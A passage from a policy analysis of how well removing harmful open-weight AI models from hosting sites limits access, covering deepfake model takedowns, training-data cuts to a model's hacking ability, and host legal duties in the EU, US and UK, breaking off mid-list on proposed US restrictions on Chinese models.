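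Others look for another copy, and for a well-known model they can often find one. The developer may have published it on a second host, or a user may have uploaded it again. Archives collect models that hosts have removed, and people share files over peer-to-peer networks. Derivative models usually stay up too, including compressed versions, which may be all that a person's computer can run. Inference services that already have the weights can keep selling access.

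An obscure model may have no other copy, so removing it may be close to final. This matters for people who are not famous. One model in *Deepfakes on Demand* imitated someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Few strangers would save a copy of a model like that, so taking down one repository might well be enough.

### A formula for the reduction

Two numbers give a rough estimate of how much a removal reduces access for future users. Let s be the share of users who came through the host, and r the share of those users who find another copy. Then:

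reduction in access = s(1 − r)

Suppose 1,000 people would have obtained a model next month, 900 of them from the host (s = 0.9). If the host then removes it and 30% of the 900 find another copy (r = 0.3), 630 people go without, a reduction of 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. These numbers are illustrative, and there seem to be no published measurements of s or r for any major host.

| Share who find another copy (r) | Reduction if s = 0.5 | Reduction if s = 0.9 |
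|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 81% |
| 30% | 35% | 63% |
| 70% | 15% | 27% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

A host's size strongly affects how much a removal reduces access when other copies of the model are hard to find, but if almost everyone can find another copy, even removal by a host with 90% of the users reduces access very little.

The value of s also depends on who counts as a user. Suppose 10,000 people download a large language model, 90% of them from one host, while another 90,000 use it through inference services. Only 9,000 of the 100,000 users got the model from the host, so s is 0.09, and with r = 0.3 the removal reduces access by about 6%. This case is probably more realistic for the largest models, which few people can run themselves.

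To estimate s, researchers would need comparable download counts from every host and usage figures from inference services. Estimating r is harder. Researchers could use a host's logs of failed requests for the missing repository, with automatic requests filtered out, to see how many people tried to get the model. Other hosts could then count downloads of files with the same hash. Because interest in any model changes over time, researchers would have to compare those counts with downloads of a similar model that stayed up. Publishers sometimes delete popular models for their own reasons, and these deletions would make good test cases, although people may try harder to find a banned model.

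### Evidence from earlier removals

Most of the evidence on what users do after a removal concerns fake sexual images. In February 2018 Reddit banned its main forum for them, and many members moved to a dedicated site, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). That site later called itself the largest community of its kind. It shut down in 2025, about a week after it became clear that a US law against such images would pass.

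*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied three other forums after the new law and the closure. It estimated what would have happened without these events by comparing the forums' sections for fake images with their sections for other pornography. People shared and requested more fake images than estimated, and in some cases new contributors appeared.

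This is good evidence that some people moved, but it can't show how many gave up. If the closed site had 100,000 users and 10,000 joined the three forums, the forums would be noticeably busier even if the other 90,000 had stopped. The forums also deal in finished images, which are easier to share and use than the models that make them.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that users made an organised effort to copy Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face and saved more than 5,000. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined 221,304 files on Civitai before the ban and found that 33,804 imitated real people. Together these figures suggest that the effort saved about 15% of the banned models.

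That 15% is a share of models, whereas r is a share of users, and people presumably saved the most popular models first. If the saved models accounted for 60% of earlier downloads, most users could still have found what they wanted. But they would have had to know where to look, and Hugging Face later removed some of the copies.

### What *Monet* measured

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) made the broadest survey of how harmful image models spread between sites. They counted a use as harmful if the written policy of at least one of seven hosts prohibited or restricted it. They searched eight sites for 99 keywords drawn from those policies and collected 42,906 candidate models. They then used GPT-5 to check each candidate's page, first to confirm that the model generated images from text, which left 28,948, and then to judge whether the page advertised a harmful use.

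The resulting sample contained 23,947 harmful models, with data up to May 2026. Two people reviewed 500 random models at each step. In the final step, about 88% of the harmful categories GPT-5 assigned were correct, and GPT-5 found about 94% of the categories the reviewers assigned. The survey will have missed models whose pages don't reveal what the models are for.

The survey uses "harmful" broadly. About 76% of the models were for sexual or nude content, much of which is legal in many countries, and 38% infringed intellectual property, often by depicting characters from films or comics. Only 935, or about 4%, imitated real people. The survey also counted each version and each copy of a model separately.

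One of the eight sites is an archive that lists models from other hosts and publishes no content policy. It had 8,318 of the harmful models. Of these, 997 (11.99%) had come from Civitai, which had since removed them.

The 11.99% figure is easy to misread, partly because the paper's abstract describes it as a share of harmful models in general. The 997 models are only about 4% of the whole sample. The figure also isn't the share of banned models that the archive preserved, because calculating that would require knowing how many models Civitai had removed. The archive would have preserved about 90% of them if Civitai had removed 1,100, but only 5% if it had removed 20,000.

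The figure isn't an estimate of r either, because a model can be on an archive without anyone downloading it. The archive shows download counts, but these probably include downloads from the original hosts. They average about 23,000 per harmful model, which would mean more than 190 million downloads in total, and that seems far too many for an archive.

Wang and colleagues also found that nearly four-fifths of the harmful models the archive gained in April 2025 arrived from Civitai on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. They describe this as a migration and suggest that the new rules may have influenced developers' choice of platform. But so many uploads in one day look more like bulk copying by a few people. The number of new harmful models on Civitai also barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May, so most developers apparently did not leave.

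The archive depends on ordinary hosts for many of its files. It linked to Hugging Face copies of 2,099 of the harmful models, and only 424 accounts had uploaded those copies. Hugging Face could therefore break many of these links by reviewing a few hundred accounts. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share the hashes of files they remove, so that other hosts know which files to check for. Sharing hashes would work fairly well against bulk copying, but not against altered versions.

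### Two kinds of harm

How much a 63% reduction helps depends on the harm. Fake sexual images do more harm when more people make them. If 63% fewer people get a model, and those who still get it make the average number of images, there will be 63% fewer images. The real reduction is probably smaller, because the heaviest users have the most reason to look for another copy. But even a 40% reduction would spare many people.

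A removal may also discourage people from making new models, an effect the formula leaves out. Civitai had a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models, and *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* argues that it encouraged them to make more. A creator who moves to an obscure archive loses most of their audience and perhaps their income. Targeting a new victim usually requires a new model, so fewer active creators would probably mean fewer victims.

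The same reduction is worth much less when one capable actor could do most of the damage, for example by releasing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. One success is then enough, as with leaks from a gated model. Suppose ten groups want a model for such an attack, and after the removal each still has an independent 37% chance of getting it. The chance that all ten fail is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%, so the removal only lowers the chance that at least one group gets the model from 100% to about 99%.

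Even 37% is probably too low for a group like this. The r of 0.3 is an average over all users, many of whom give up at the first error page. A group with money, skilled staff and a plan will search much harder. If its r is 0.95 and its s is 0.9, the removal reduces its chance of getting the model by only 4.5 percentage points. The removal could still be worth doing for a catastrophic risk, but a government would be unwise to rely on it.

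How much a removal reduces the harm from hacking depends on who the attackers are. Thousands of unskilled criminals running small frauds do damage roughly in proportion to their number, so a removal can help by keeping the model from some of them. It does much less to stop one expert team from breaking into a hospital network.

A single download can also serve many people. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 entries for harmful image models on two commercial inference services. Shutting down one website that uses a model to make fake nudes may do more good than a removal that stops hundreds of hobbyists.

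### Why timing matters

A removal is most effective before copies have spread. The table below assumes that half of a model's remaining downloads happen every four weeks, that 90% of users come through the host, and that r rises over time as people make more copies. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Time of action | Downloads still to come | r | Reduction in the model's total downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
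| Before release, by the developer | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 6 hours after release | 99% | 10% | 80% |
| 1 week after release | 84% | 30% | 53% |
| 6 months after release | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

Before release, outsiders can get the model only through a leak or theft. Refusing an upload restricts access less than not releasing the model, because the developer can go to another host, but the host doesn't have to deal with copies already in circulation.

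Larger models take longer to download, which gives a host more time to remove them before copies spread. At one gigabit per second, Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to download. If a host removed the model within two hours, hardly anyone on such a connection would have a complete copy. But the operator of a data centre with a line ten times as fast could download it in about 21 minutes and then share it. A 200-megabyte add-on for an image model takes less than two seconds on the slower line, so a host would have to screen it before publishing it.

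Acting within hours requires preparation, because properly testing a model's hacking ability could take longer than that. The abilities of closed models give some warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

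If a closed model can break into a certain kind of network today, a host can expect an open-weight model to do the same in about six months. The host can use that time to prepare tests, find people who can judge the results and decide what score would justify holding back an upload. Few developers release models this large, so a host could ask them to submit the files a few days early. But developers might refuse, and a rival host could win their business by not asking.

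Removing a model months after its release mostly affects people who have only just heard of it. This can still help against fake nudes, since new users keep appearing. It helps much less with a model whose hacking ability makes it dangerous, because by then anyone serious about using it has probably had time to get a copy, and another developer may have published a model that is at least as good.

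### Does restriction push use out of sight?

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a legal ban on dangerous weights could reduce access, because most people would need a host such as Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company such as Amazon to run them, and US law can reach both. MacCarthy quotes and rejects the AI reporter Tony Peng's argument that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers while criminals abroad downloaded the files.

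MacCarthy accepts that a banned model would continue to exist, but expects it to become about as unattractive to ordinary companies as stolen credit cards. In the formula, a ban covering every US host would raise s, and the legal risk would lower r. This is most plausible for businesses such as banks, which would not build their customer service on an illegal model from an archive, however good it was.

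MacCarthy compares such a ban to gun control, which also fails to stop every criminal. The comparison is limited because guns, unlike model files, can't be copied for free. Sexual images of children, which MacCarthy also mentions, are a closer parallel because they are files too. Laws against them have not eliminated them, but people can't openly share them on mainstream sites. MacCarthy concedes that foreign hosts and users are a problem and proposes cooperation with China on a few clearly shared dangers.

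In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) expects that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels and to providers outside Western rules, where there is less oversight. Restrictions would also harm poorer countries most, because many of them lack the computing power to train their own models. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer GPUs.

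Gomes's evidence for displacement is mostly indirect. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. People evade restrictions when they want something badly enough, but neither case involves a model that a host removed. The figures also don't include how many people obeyed the restrictions, and without that number we can't judge whether the restrictions did more good than harm.

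The argument also depends on how much supervision users had before the removal. Someone who downloads a model from Hugging Face and runs it at home is already unsupervised. If they get it from an archive instead, Hugging Face loses a download record, and the user may lose a warning label and a scan for malicious code. But a ban that also covers inference services could reduce supervision more, because customers who switch to running the model themselves no longer go through the services' filters.

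This suggests a compromise in which hosts stop offering a dangerous model's weights but a few supervised services still let people use it. Gomes also expects more people to stay within a supervised system if it gives them a legal way to use the model. The compromise would not help researchers who need the weights, or companies that can't send their data to someone else's servers.

Displacement also changes the mix of people who still use the model. In the earlier example, 370 of the 1,000 users still have access after the removal. If ten of the original users were criminals and all of them found another copy, their share of users would rise from 1% to 2.7%. An archive's users might therefore look more dangerous than the host's did, even though the number of criminals had not changed.

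### Safeguards that stay with the file

Developers can also make a model less dangerous before release by removing dangerous material from its training data. Every copy is then less capable, whether it comes from a host or an archive. Removing the model's refusals doesn't restore the missing skills. Someone could train them back in, but this would probably take more data and expertise than removing refusals.

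Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The model is a version of Kimi K3 with much more training (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*), and its hacking ability rose steadily during that training (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the training data and to security exercises that the model practised on, and removed both. It kept general programming tasks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026).

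Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to gain the ability to run arbitrary code. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

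The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model is still very good at hacking. Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing weights that pushed hacking ability beyond what was already available. According to Moonshot, the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so even if every copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro disappeared, attackers would have a slightly better alternative.

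AISI's own tests in December suggest that the cuts left plenty of hacking ability. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro broke all the way into a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts. Claude Mythos 5, to which Anthropic restricts access, did so in two. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks.

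AISI ran too few attempts to show that Kimi is the better hacker, and the networks had no human defenders. AISI also did not test the version trained on the full data, so its results can't show how much difference the removal made. Still, removing some of the training data hardly makes a model that matches Mythos 5 safe to distribute.

Removing training data might work better in fields other than hacking. Hacking overlaps so much with programming that a developer can't remove all of the relevant data without making the model worse at its main job. Detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus are narrower knowledge, and a model without them could still be useful to nearly everyone.

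## Legal duties of hosts for unlawful models

Most of the removals described so far were voluntary or followed pressure from suppliers. A host may also have a legal duty to remove a model, but legislators wrote most of the relevant laws for posts, pictures and videos, and it is often unclear how far they cover model weights.

### Is a model content, a tool or both?

Content laws usually require a host to remove an illegal picture once the host knows about it, but a tool that could make the same picture may be legal to distribute.

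A model can count as content if it has memorised its training data. Gorwa and Veale compare such a model to a compressed file. Few people would argue that an illegal photograph becomes legal inside a ZIP archive, so a host should be responsible for one that a simple prompt can retrieve from a model. Cooper and Grimmelmann take a similar view of copyright in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024).

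Courts have differed on whether AI models contain copies of the works they were trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that the image model Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy, because the model did not store the photographs it had learned from. A week later a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which simple prompts could reproduce. The Munich case involved proven memorisation, so the two rulings don't necessarily conflict.

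Fake nudes are a harder case, because the model usually contains no illegal picture. An add-on may have learned a woman's face from ordinary photographs, and the nude image doesn't exist until a user generates it. Gorwa and Veale ask when the law should treat such a model as equivalent to the image. The law could do so when someone bundles the model with a suitable prompt, when someone publishes such prompts, or as soon as the model is able to produce the image. The last option would cover many general image models.

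Hosts store millions of files that no employee has looked at, so most of these laws hold them responsible only once they know about a problem. The laws differ on how much a host must know and how quickly it must act.

### European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to all hosts since February 2024, exempts a host from liability for users' uploads as long as it doesn't know they are illegal. Once it knows, it must act "expeditiously", which the DSA does not define in hours. A host that loses the exemption is liable only if someone shows that it broke another law, such as a national law on intimate images.

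The DSA's definition of illegal content is broad enough to include models. It covers information that breaks EU or national law "in itself or in relation to an activity", so whether a model is illegal content depends mainly on whether another law prohibits it.

Hosts must let anyone report illegal material. A report counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. The host must then decide in good time, tell the person who complained its decision, and give the uploader reasons for any removal. Hosts have no general duty to search their files for illegal material. The strictest rules apply only to platforms that regulators have designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gorwa and Veale note that GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in 2023, and thought Hugging Face was probably smaller.

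Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also had a ban aimed at the tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. A provider, meaning roughly the developer, breaks the ban in either of two cases:

- The system's intended purpose is to generate such material.
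- The system foreseeably and reproducibly generates it without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable safeguards.

According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The second case could affect major developers, including those whose image-editing models failed AI Forensics' undressing test. They may now need safeguards, and the regulation mentions cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. If users get around the safeguards, the developer must make reasonable corrections. What is reasonable depends partly on whether the release was open-source, presumably because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

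The ban probably doesn't apply directly to a host that only stores the file. It covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices* defines placing on the market as making a system available for the first time, which a provider does under its own name. That describes the uploader better than the host. Gorwa and Veale considered whether a host could count as a "distributor" under the draft AI Act, but thought this would conflict with the liability shield.

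It is also unclear whether a bare file of weights is an "AI system". The AI Act distinguishes models from systems, which have further parts such as a user interface. An add-on file is not even a complete model, while a web app on Hugging Face's Spaces fits the definition of a system much better. The European Commission may clarify this in its guidelines on the ban, which are still a draft open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

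The ban can still affect hosts indirectly. If an uploader's model breaks the AI Act, it is illegal content under the DSA, and the host must act on a well-documented report. The AI Act's other duties for general-purpose models, such as summarising the training data, also fall on the developer.

Data protection law may require more of hosts. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Russmedia* on a fake advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services. The court held that the website should have checked before publication whether the advertiser was the woman shown or had her consent, and that it could not rely on the liability exemption for hosts. If courts applied this reasoning to models with a real person's name and likeness, hosts would have to screen uploads. No court seems to have done so.

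### United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a host as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Unlike the DSA's liability exemption, it generally still protects a host that does nothing after receiving a complaint. It also protects hosts that remove material in good faith. The main exceptions are federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

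A model file is probably "information" in this sense, but earlier cases are an imperfect comparison. In 2019 Wisconsin's Supreme Court relied on Section 230 to dismiss a claim against Armslist, a website where a killer had found his gun. Armslist carried only the advertisement for the gun, whereas a model host delivers the model itself. A host that also runs the model on its own hardware helps produce each image, so its claim to protection is weaker.

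The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects hosts from copyright claims if they meet certain conditions, including promptly removing material after a valid notice. The uploader can object, and the host can then restore the file after ten working days unless the complainant sues. The DMCA rarely helps the target of a fake nude, because she owns the copyright in her selfies but usually not in other people's photographs of her, and nobody has copyright in a face. She could use the DMCA to remove stolen selfies from a repository, but it is uncertain whether she could use it against a model trained on them.

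The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people, including realistic fakes, without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly carry user-generated content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

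The Act probably covers only images. One could argue that it also covers models, because its definition of a visual depiction, taken from an older law, includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". But a photo file always produces the same picture, while a model needs a prompt and can produce any number of different ones. A file of weights also cannot be viewed, and the Act defines a fake as an image that a reasonable viewer could not distinguish from a real one.

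### United Kingdom

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and to take it down swiftly once they know about it. These duties began in March 2025 and also apply to foreign platforms with enough links to the UK. The regulator, Ofcom, can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue and ask a court to block a site, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Act's definition of content includes "data of any description", which covers weights, but its test for illegal content refers to words, images, speech and sounds, which fits a model less well.

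The newer *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers the tools directly. Since 29 June 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images. A thing can be a program, information in electronic form or a service. It qualifies if a reasonable person would consider it to be for that use, so an uploader can't rely on a bland description. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the thing from being used without consent.

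A host doesn't commit this offence by storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was and removed it promptly after finding out. This resembles the DSA's liability exemption, but here the host risks prosecution as well as a claim for damages.

Parliament created a similar offence for tools made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It also covers possession, and hosts have the same exemption. In July 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed this offence as awaiting a start date. Ministers clarified that the offence covers services too, and a peer in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) welcomed this because modern AI often runs in the cloud. Older law may already cover some of these models, because it treats data "capable of conversion" into a realistic abuse image as the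 image itself.

Testing such a model is legally risky, because a successful test creates an illegal image. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power to let approved organisations possess these tools for testing. A host without permission should probably leave testing to the authorities.

### One complaint in three jurisdictions

Suppose a woman finds a repository on an American host that also serves Europe. The repository contains an add-on tuned to make sexual images of her, two realistic nude samples and a description that names her. At 9 a.m. on Monday, she sends the host the page's address, her contact details and a signed statement that she did not consent. The host did not know about the repository before her notice.

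| Jurisdiction | Sample images | Add-on file | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Remove expeditiously; no fixed number of hours | The same, if it is clearly illegal | Whether an add-on is an "AI system" |
| US | Remove by 9 a.m. on Wednesday and look for identical copies | No clear federal duty | Whether a court would treat weights as an image |
| UK | Remove swiftly; within 48 hours when a new duty is in force | Remove promptly to keep the host's exemption | Whether the offence reaches a foreign host |

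The British 48-hour duty also comes from the 2026 Act. It carries personal criminal liability for people who fail to comply, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). Only some of the Act's provisions came into force on 29 June, as DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes.

The host's simplest response is to disable the whole repository on Monday. In the EU, it would also have to explain the decision to the uploader. If it followed only US law, it could delete the two pictures and keep offering the model file that can make thousands more.

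British prosecutors might struggle to prosecute the host if it left the add-on up. The generator offence covers acts abroad by UK nationals and UK companies, but this host is neither. Prosecutors would have to argue that it supplied the file in England or Wales, for example because people there downloaded it.

The case becomes harder if the repository has no sample images and the add-on has a meaningless name. Staff then have only the woman's word, and generating a nude to check would repeat the harm. It could also be a crime, since the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought an offence of creating such images into force on 6 February. Staff could instead use the model to generate ordinary portraits. If these reliably show her face and the add-on is made for a pornographic model, staff have strong evidence for her claim.

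None of these laws clearly requires the host to look for altered copies of the add-on. If someone uploads a slightly modified version, she will probably have to find and report it herself.

### Civitai's withdrawal from the UK

The best-documented effect of these laws on a model host is that Civitai left the UK. It blocked British visitors at 11:59 p.m. UTC on 24 July 2025, just before the Online Safety Act's duties to protect children took effect. In a notice that a user copied into the forum thread *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, Civitai blamed biometric age checks, complex risk assessments and personal liability for staff, and said the burden was too great for a team its size.

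Ofcom accepts alternatives to biometric checks, such as credit-card checks, but those were of little use to a company that had lost its card processor two months earlier. The lost income probably also made lawyers and compliance staff harder to afford. The law may therefore not have been the only reason for leaving, though it was the stated one.

The block cut British visitors off from every model on the site, including lawful ones, unless they used a VPN. It did little for British victims, because someone in another country could still download a model of a British woman and post the results. Ofcom considers it a service's own choice whether to block UK users instead of protecting them. Ofcom (2026) concluded in July that such a block was the most the Act could achieve against a foreign suicide forum. The UK can push a host out of its market but has much less power over what the host offers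 elsewhere.

In autumn 2026, Ofcom contacted 25 high-risk services in a programme focused on adult and messaging sites. Several began adopting a system that detects known intimate images by their hashes, and several others blocked UK users, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*.

### Removing too much or too little

Hosts have a financial reason to remove more than the law requires. An hour of a lawyer's time costs more than a host will earn from most free repositories, while keeping an illegal one could lead to a fine. The TAKE IT DOWN Act strengthens this incentive because it protects hosts that remove lawful images in good faith and gives uploaders no procedure for objecting.

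Copyright takedown requests show how often complaints can be wrong. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million automated requests, mostly about Google search results. About 4% targeted material that plainly didn't match the work in question, and more than a quarter raised doubts about their validity. People who report fake nudes of themselves are probably more accurate than automated software, but a politician could use a false complaint to remove a satirical model.

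For sexual models of named people, hosts' failure to act has been the bigger problem. Journalists were still finding these models on Hugging Face a year after first reporting them. Wrongly leaving such a model up also does much more harm than wrongly removing one. An uploader whose repository is removed by mistake usually still has the file and can ask the host to restore it, but a woman can't recall images of her that have already spread. A host should therefore disable such a model as soon as it gets a plausible complaint, and consider the uploader's objections afterwards.

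The same policy would be a mistake for general image models. People can misuse almost any of them to make a fake nude, and disabling a popular model after one complaint would cut off thousands of lawful users. The EU's focus on safeguards suits these models better, although a small developer may withdraw a lawful model because it can't tell which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate".

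## Government proposals to restrict classes of models through hosts

Content laws mostly deal with one file at a time. Someone reports a model, and the host decides whether to remove it. A government can also order hosts to keep out a whole class of models, such as those from one country or those above a certain level of hacking ability. US officials have considered several ways to do this to Chinese models since 2025, but by late November 2026 they had not restricted any published weights. China has drafted limits on what its own developers may send abroad.

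### Restricting by origin or by capability

A rule based on origin is easy to apply to original models, since Hugging Face could disable the accounts of Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek in minutes. The rule is much harder to apply to derivatives. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face (Cheung and Wang, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026), about 3% of all the models there. Western companies build on Chinese models too. The maker of the American coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story on AsiaOne, 2026). Thomson Reuters uses a Qwen model that it says it "substantially retrained".

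A government that restricted Chinese models would have to decide when a retrained version no longer counts as Chinese. If the rule covered only the original files, anyone could get around it by uploading a compressed copy. If it covered every model derived from them, hosts would depend on uploaders to name the parent model, and an uploader who wanted to keep a model up could leave the parent out.

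A capability rule would apply to any model that scored above a set threshold on tests of skills such as hacking or biology, whoever made it. This targets the danger more directly, but someone has to run the tests, and further training can push a derivative over the threshold even if the original model scored below it. Size is easier to measure but is a poor substitute for capability. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a report by NTIA, the US agency that advises on telecommunications and internet policy, notes that people make sexual abuse images with models well below the 10 billion parameters at which the US definition of a high-risk model begins.

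A rule restricting Chinese models would cover a tiny Qwen model that sorts customer emails but not an American model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. A rule based on capability would do the reverse. Among the strongest open-weight models, the two rules would currently cover mostly the same ones, because the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*.

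### What each instrument would require of a host

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What a host would have to do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Exporters who supply a listed company | Stop sending that company controlled technology | Downloads from the company |
| Sanctions | Americans who deal with a listed company | Close its account and probably its repositories | Copies that other people uploaded |
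| Supply-chain rule | US companies that use or offer the covered technology | Remove listed developers' models, or a defined class | Foreign hosts and disguised derivatives |
| Host liability | US companies that host Chinese models | Guarantee security and pay for breaches, or drop the models | Foreign hosts |
| Procurement ban | Government agencies and their contractors | Nothing, unless it sells to them | Private use |
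| Disclosure duty | Companies that use Chinese models | Nothing directly | Stops nobody from using a model |

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, and exporters need a licence to send controlled technology to the companies on it. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that adding Chinese AI developers to the list would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". That is legally doubtful, because a person who downloads a model from a listed company exports nothing. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the idea of using export controls on imports "puzzling".

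Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but it still publishes its GLM models on Hugging Face. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that two major American coding tools, Cursor and Windsurf, have integrated Zhipu's models. A listing may still deter cautious customers. For example, a bank's lawyers could well advise against using any model from a blacklisted company.

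Sanctions go further, because the Treasury can bar Americans from dealing with a listed company at all. The closest precedent for a host is Tornado Cash, a program for hiding where cryptocurrency came from. When the Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, GitHub took down the code and suspended developers' accounts. A month later the Treasury clarified that Americans could still copy and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction the parts of the program that nobody owned or controlled.

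Hugging Face would probably respond to sanctions on Moonshot much as GitHub did to earlier sanctions, by removing Moonshot's repositories before asking for guidance. Its obligations would be less clear for a compressed copy of Kimi K3 that a student had uploaded, because Moonshot may have rights in the model but doesn't control the student's file.

Supply-chain rules fit hosts better. Under its ICTS authority, the Commerce Department can prohibit information technology that companies under a foreign adversary's control supply to Americans. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests the department could use this power to bar US companies from hosting Chinese models, and describes two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel it to help the country's intelligence services. In January 2025 it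 banned a category of products, certain technology for internet-connected cars, from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

Applied to models, the Kaspersky approach would name developers such as Moonshot. The connected-car approach would define prohibited models and uses, and the article recommends basing those limits on test results. The comparison with Kaspersky is imperfect because antivirus software has deep access to a computer and takes constant updates from its maker, whereas a file of weights on an American server exchanges no data with Beijing.

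A liability order would let hosts decide which models to offer but make wrong decisions expensive. Axios briefly described the order that the White House considered, but didn't specify whether "host" means storing the files, running the model for customers, or both. The difference matters because an inference service can at least secure its own servers, while nobody can guarantee that a model with billions of parameters will never write faulty code for someone who downloaded it.

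Liability would also be hardest on hosts that offer models for free. Suppose a host stores 100,000 Chinese derivatives, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a breach that costs the host $5 million. The expected cost is $500,000 a year for files that bring in almost nothing, so the host would be better off deleting them all. An inference service with a 1% chance per year of a $50 million claim over one model would have the same expected cost, but it could afford to keep the model if it earned $2 million a year from it. The order would therefore tend to move Chinese models from free hosts to paid services.

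Procurement bans and disclosure duties target customers and hardly involve the host. Their effect depends on how many customers want to sell to the government or would be embarrassed by a disclosure notice on their website. A procurement rule can also affect work outside its formal scope, since a company with one government contract may prefer to use the same models for all its work.

### The US record from 2025 to 2026

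Only one US measure has dealt with the export of weights in general, and it never took effect. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world but did not cover published weights. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and Cheung and Wang report that nothing has replaced it. They cite Chinese legal scholars who point out that uploading weights to a platform like Hugging Face counts as publishing them under US law. Uploading a model there therefore puts it outside export control.

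Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling weights. That seems right for exports of published models, but too broad if they also mean to rule out the government's supply-chain power, which covers what Americans obtain from foreign companies.

What officials considered next is known only from anonymous sources. According to Axios, the administration looked at four measures in 2025:

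- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List.
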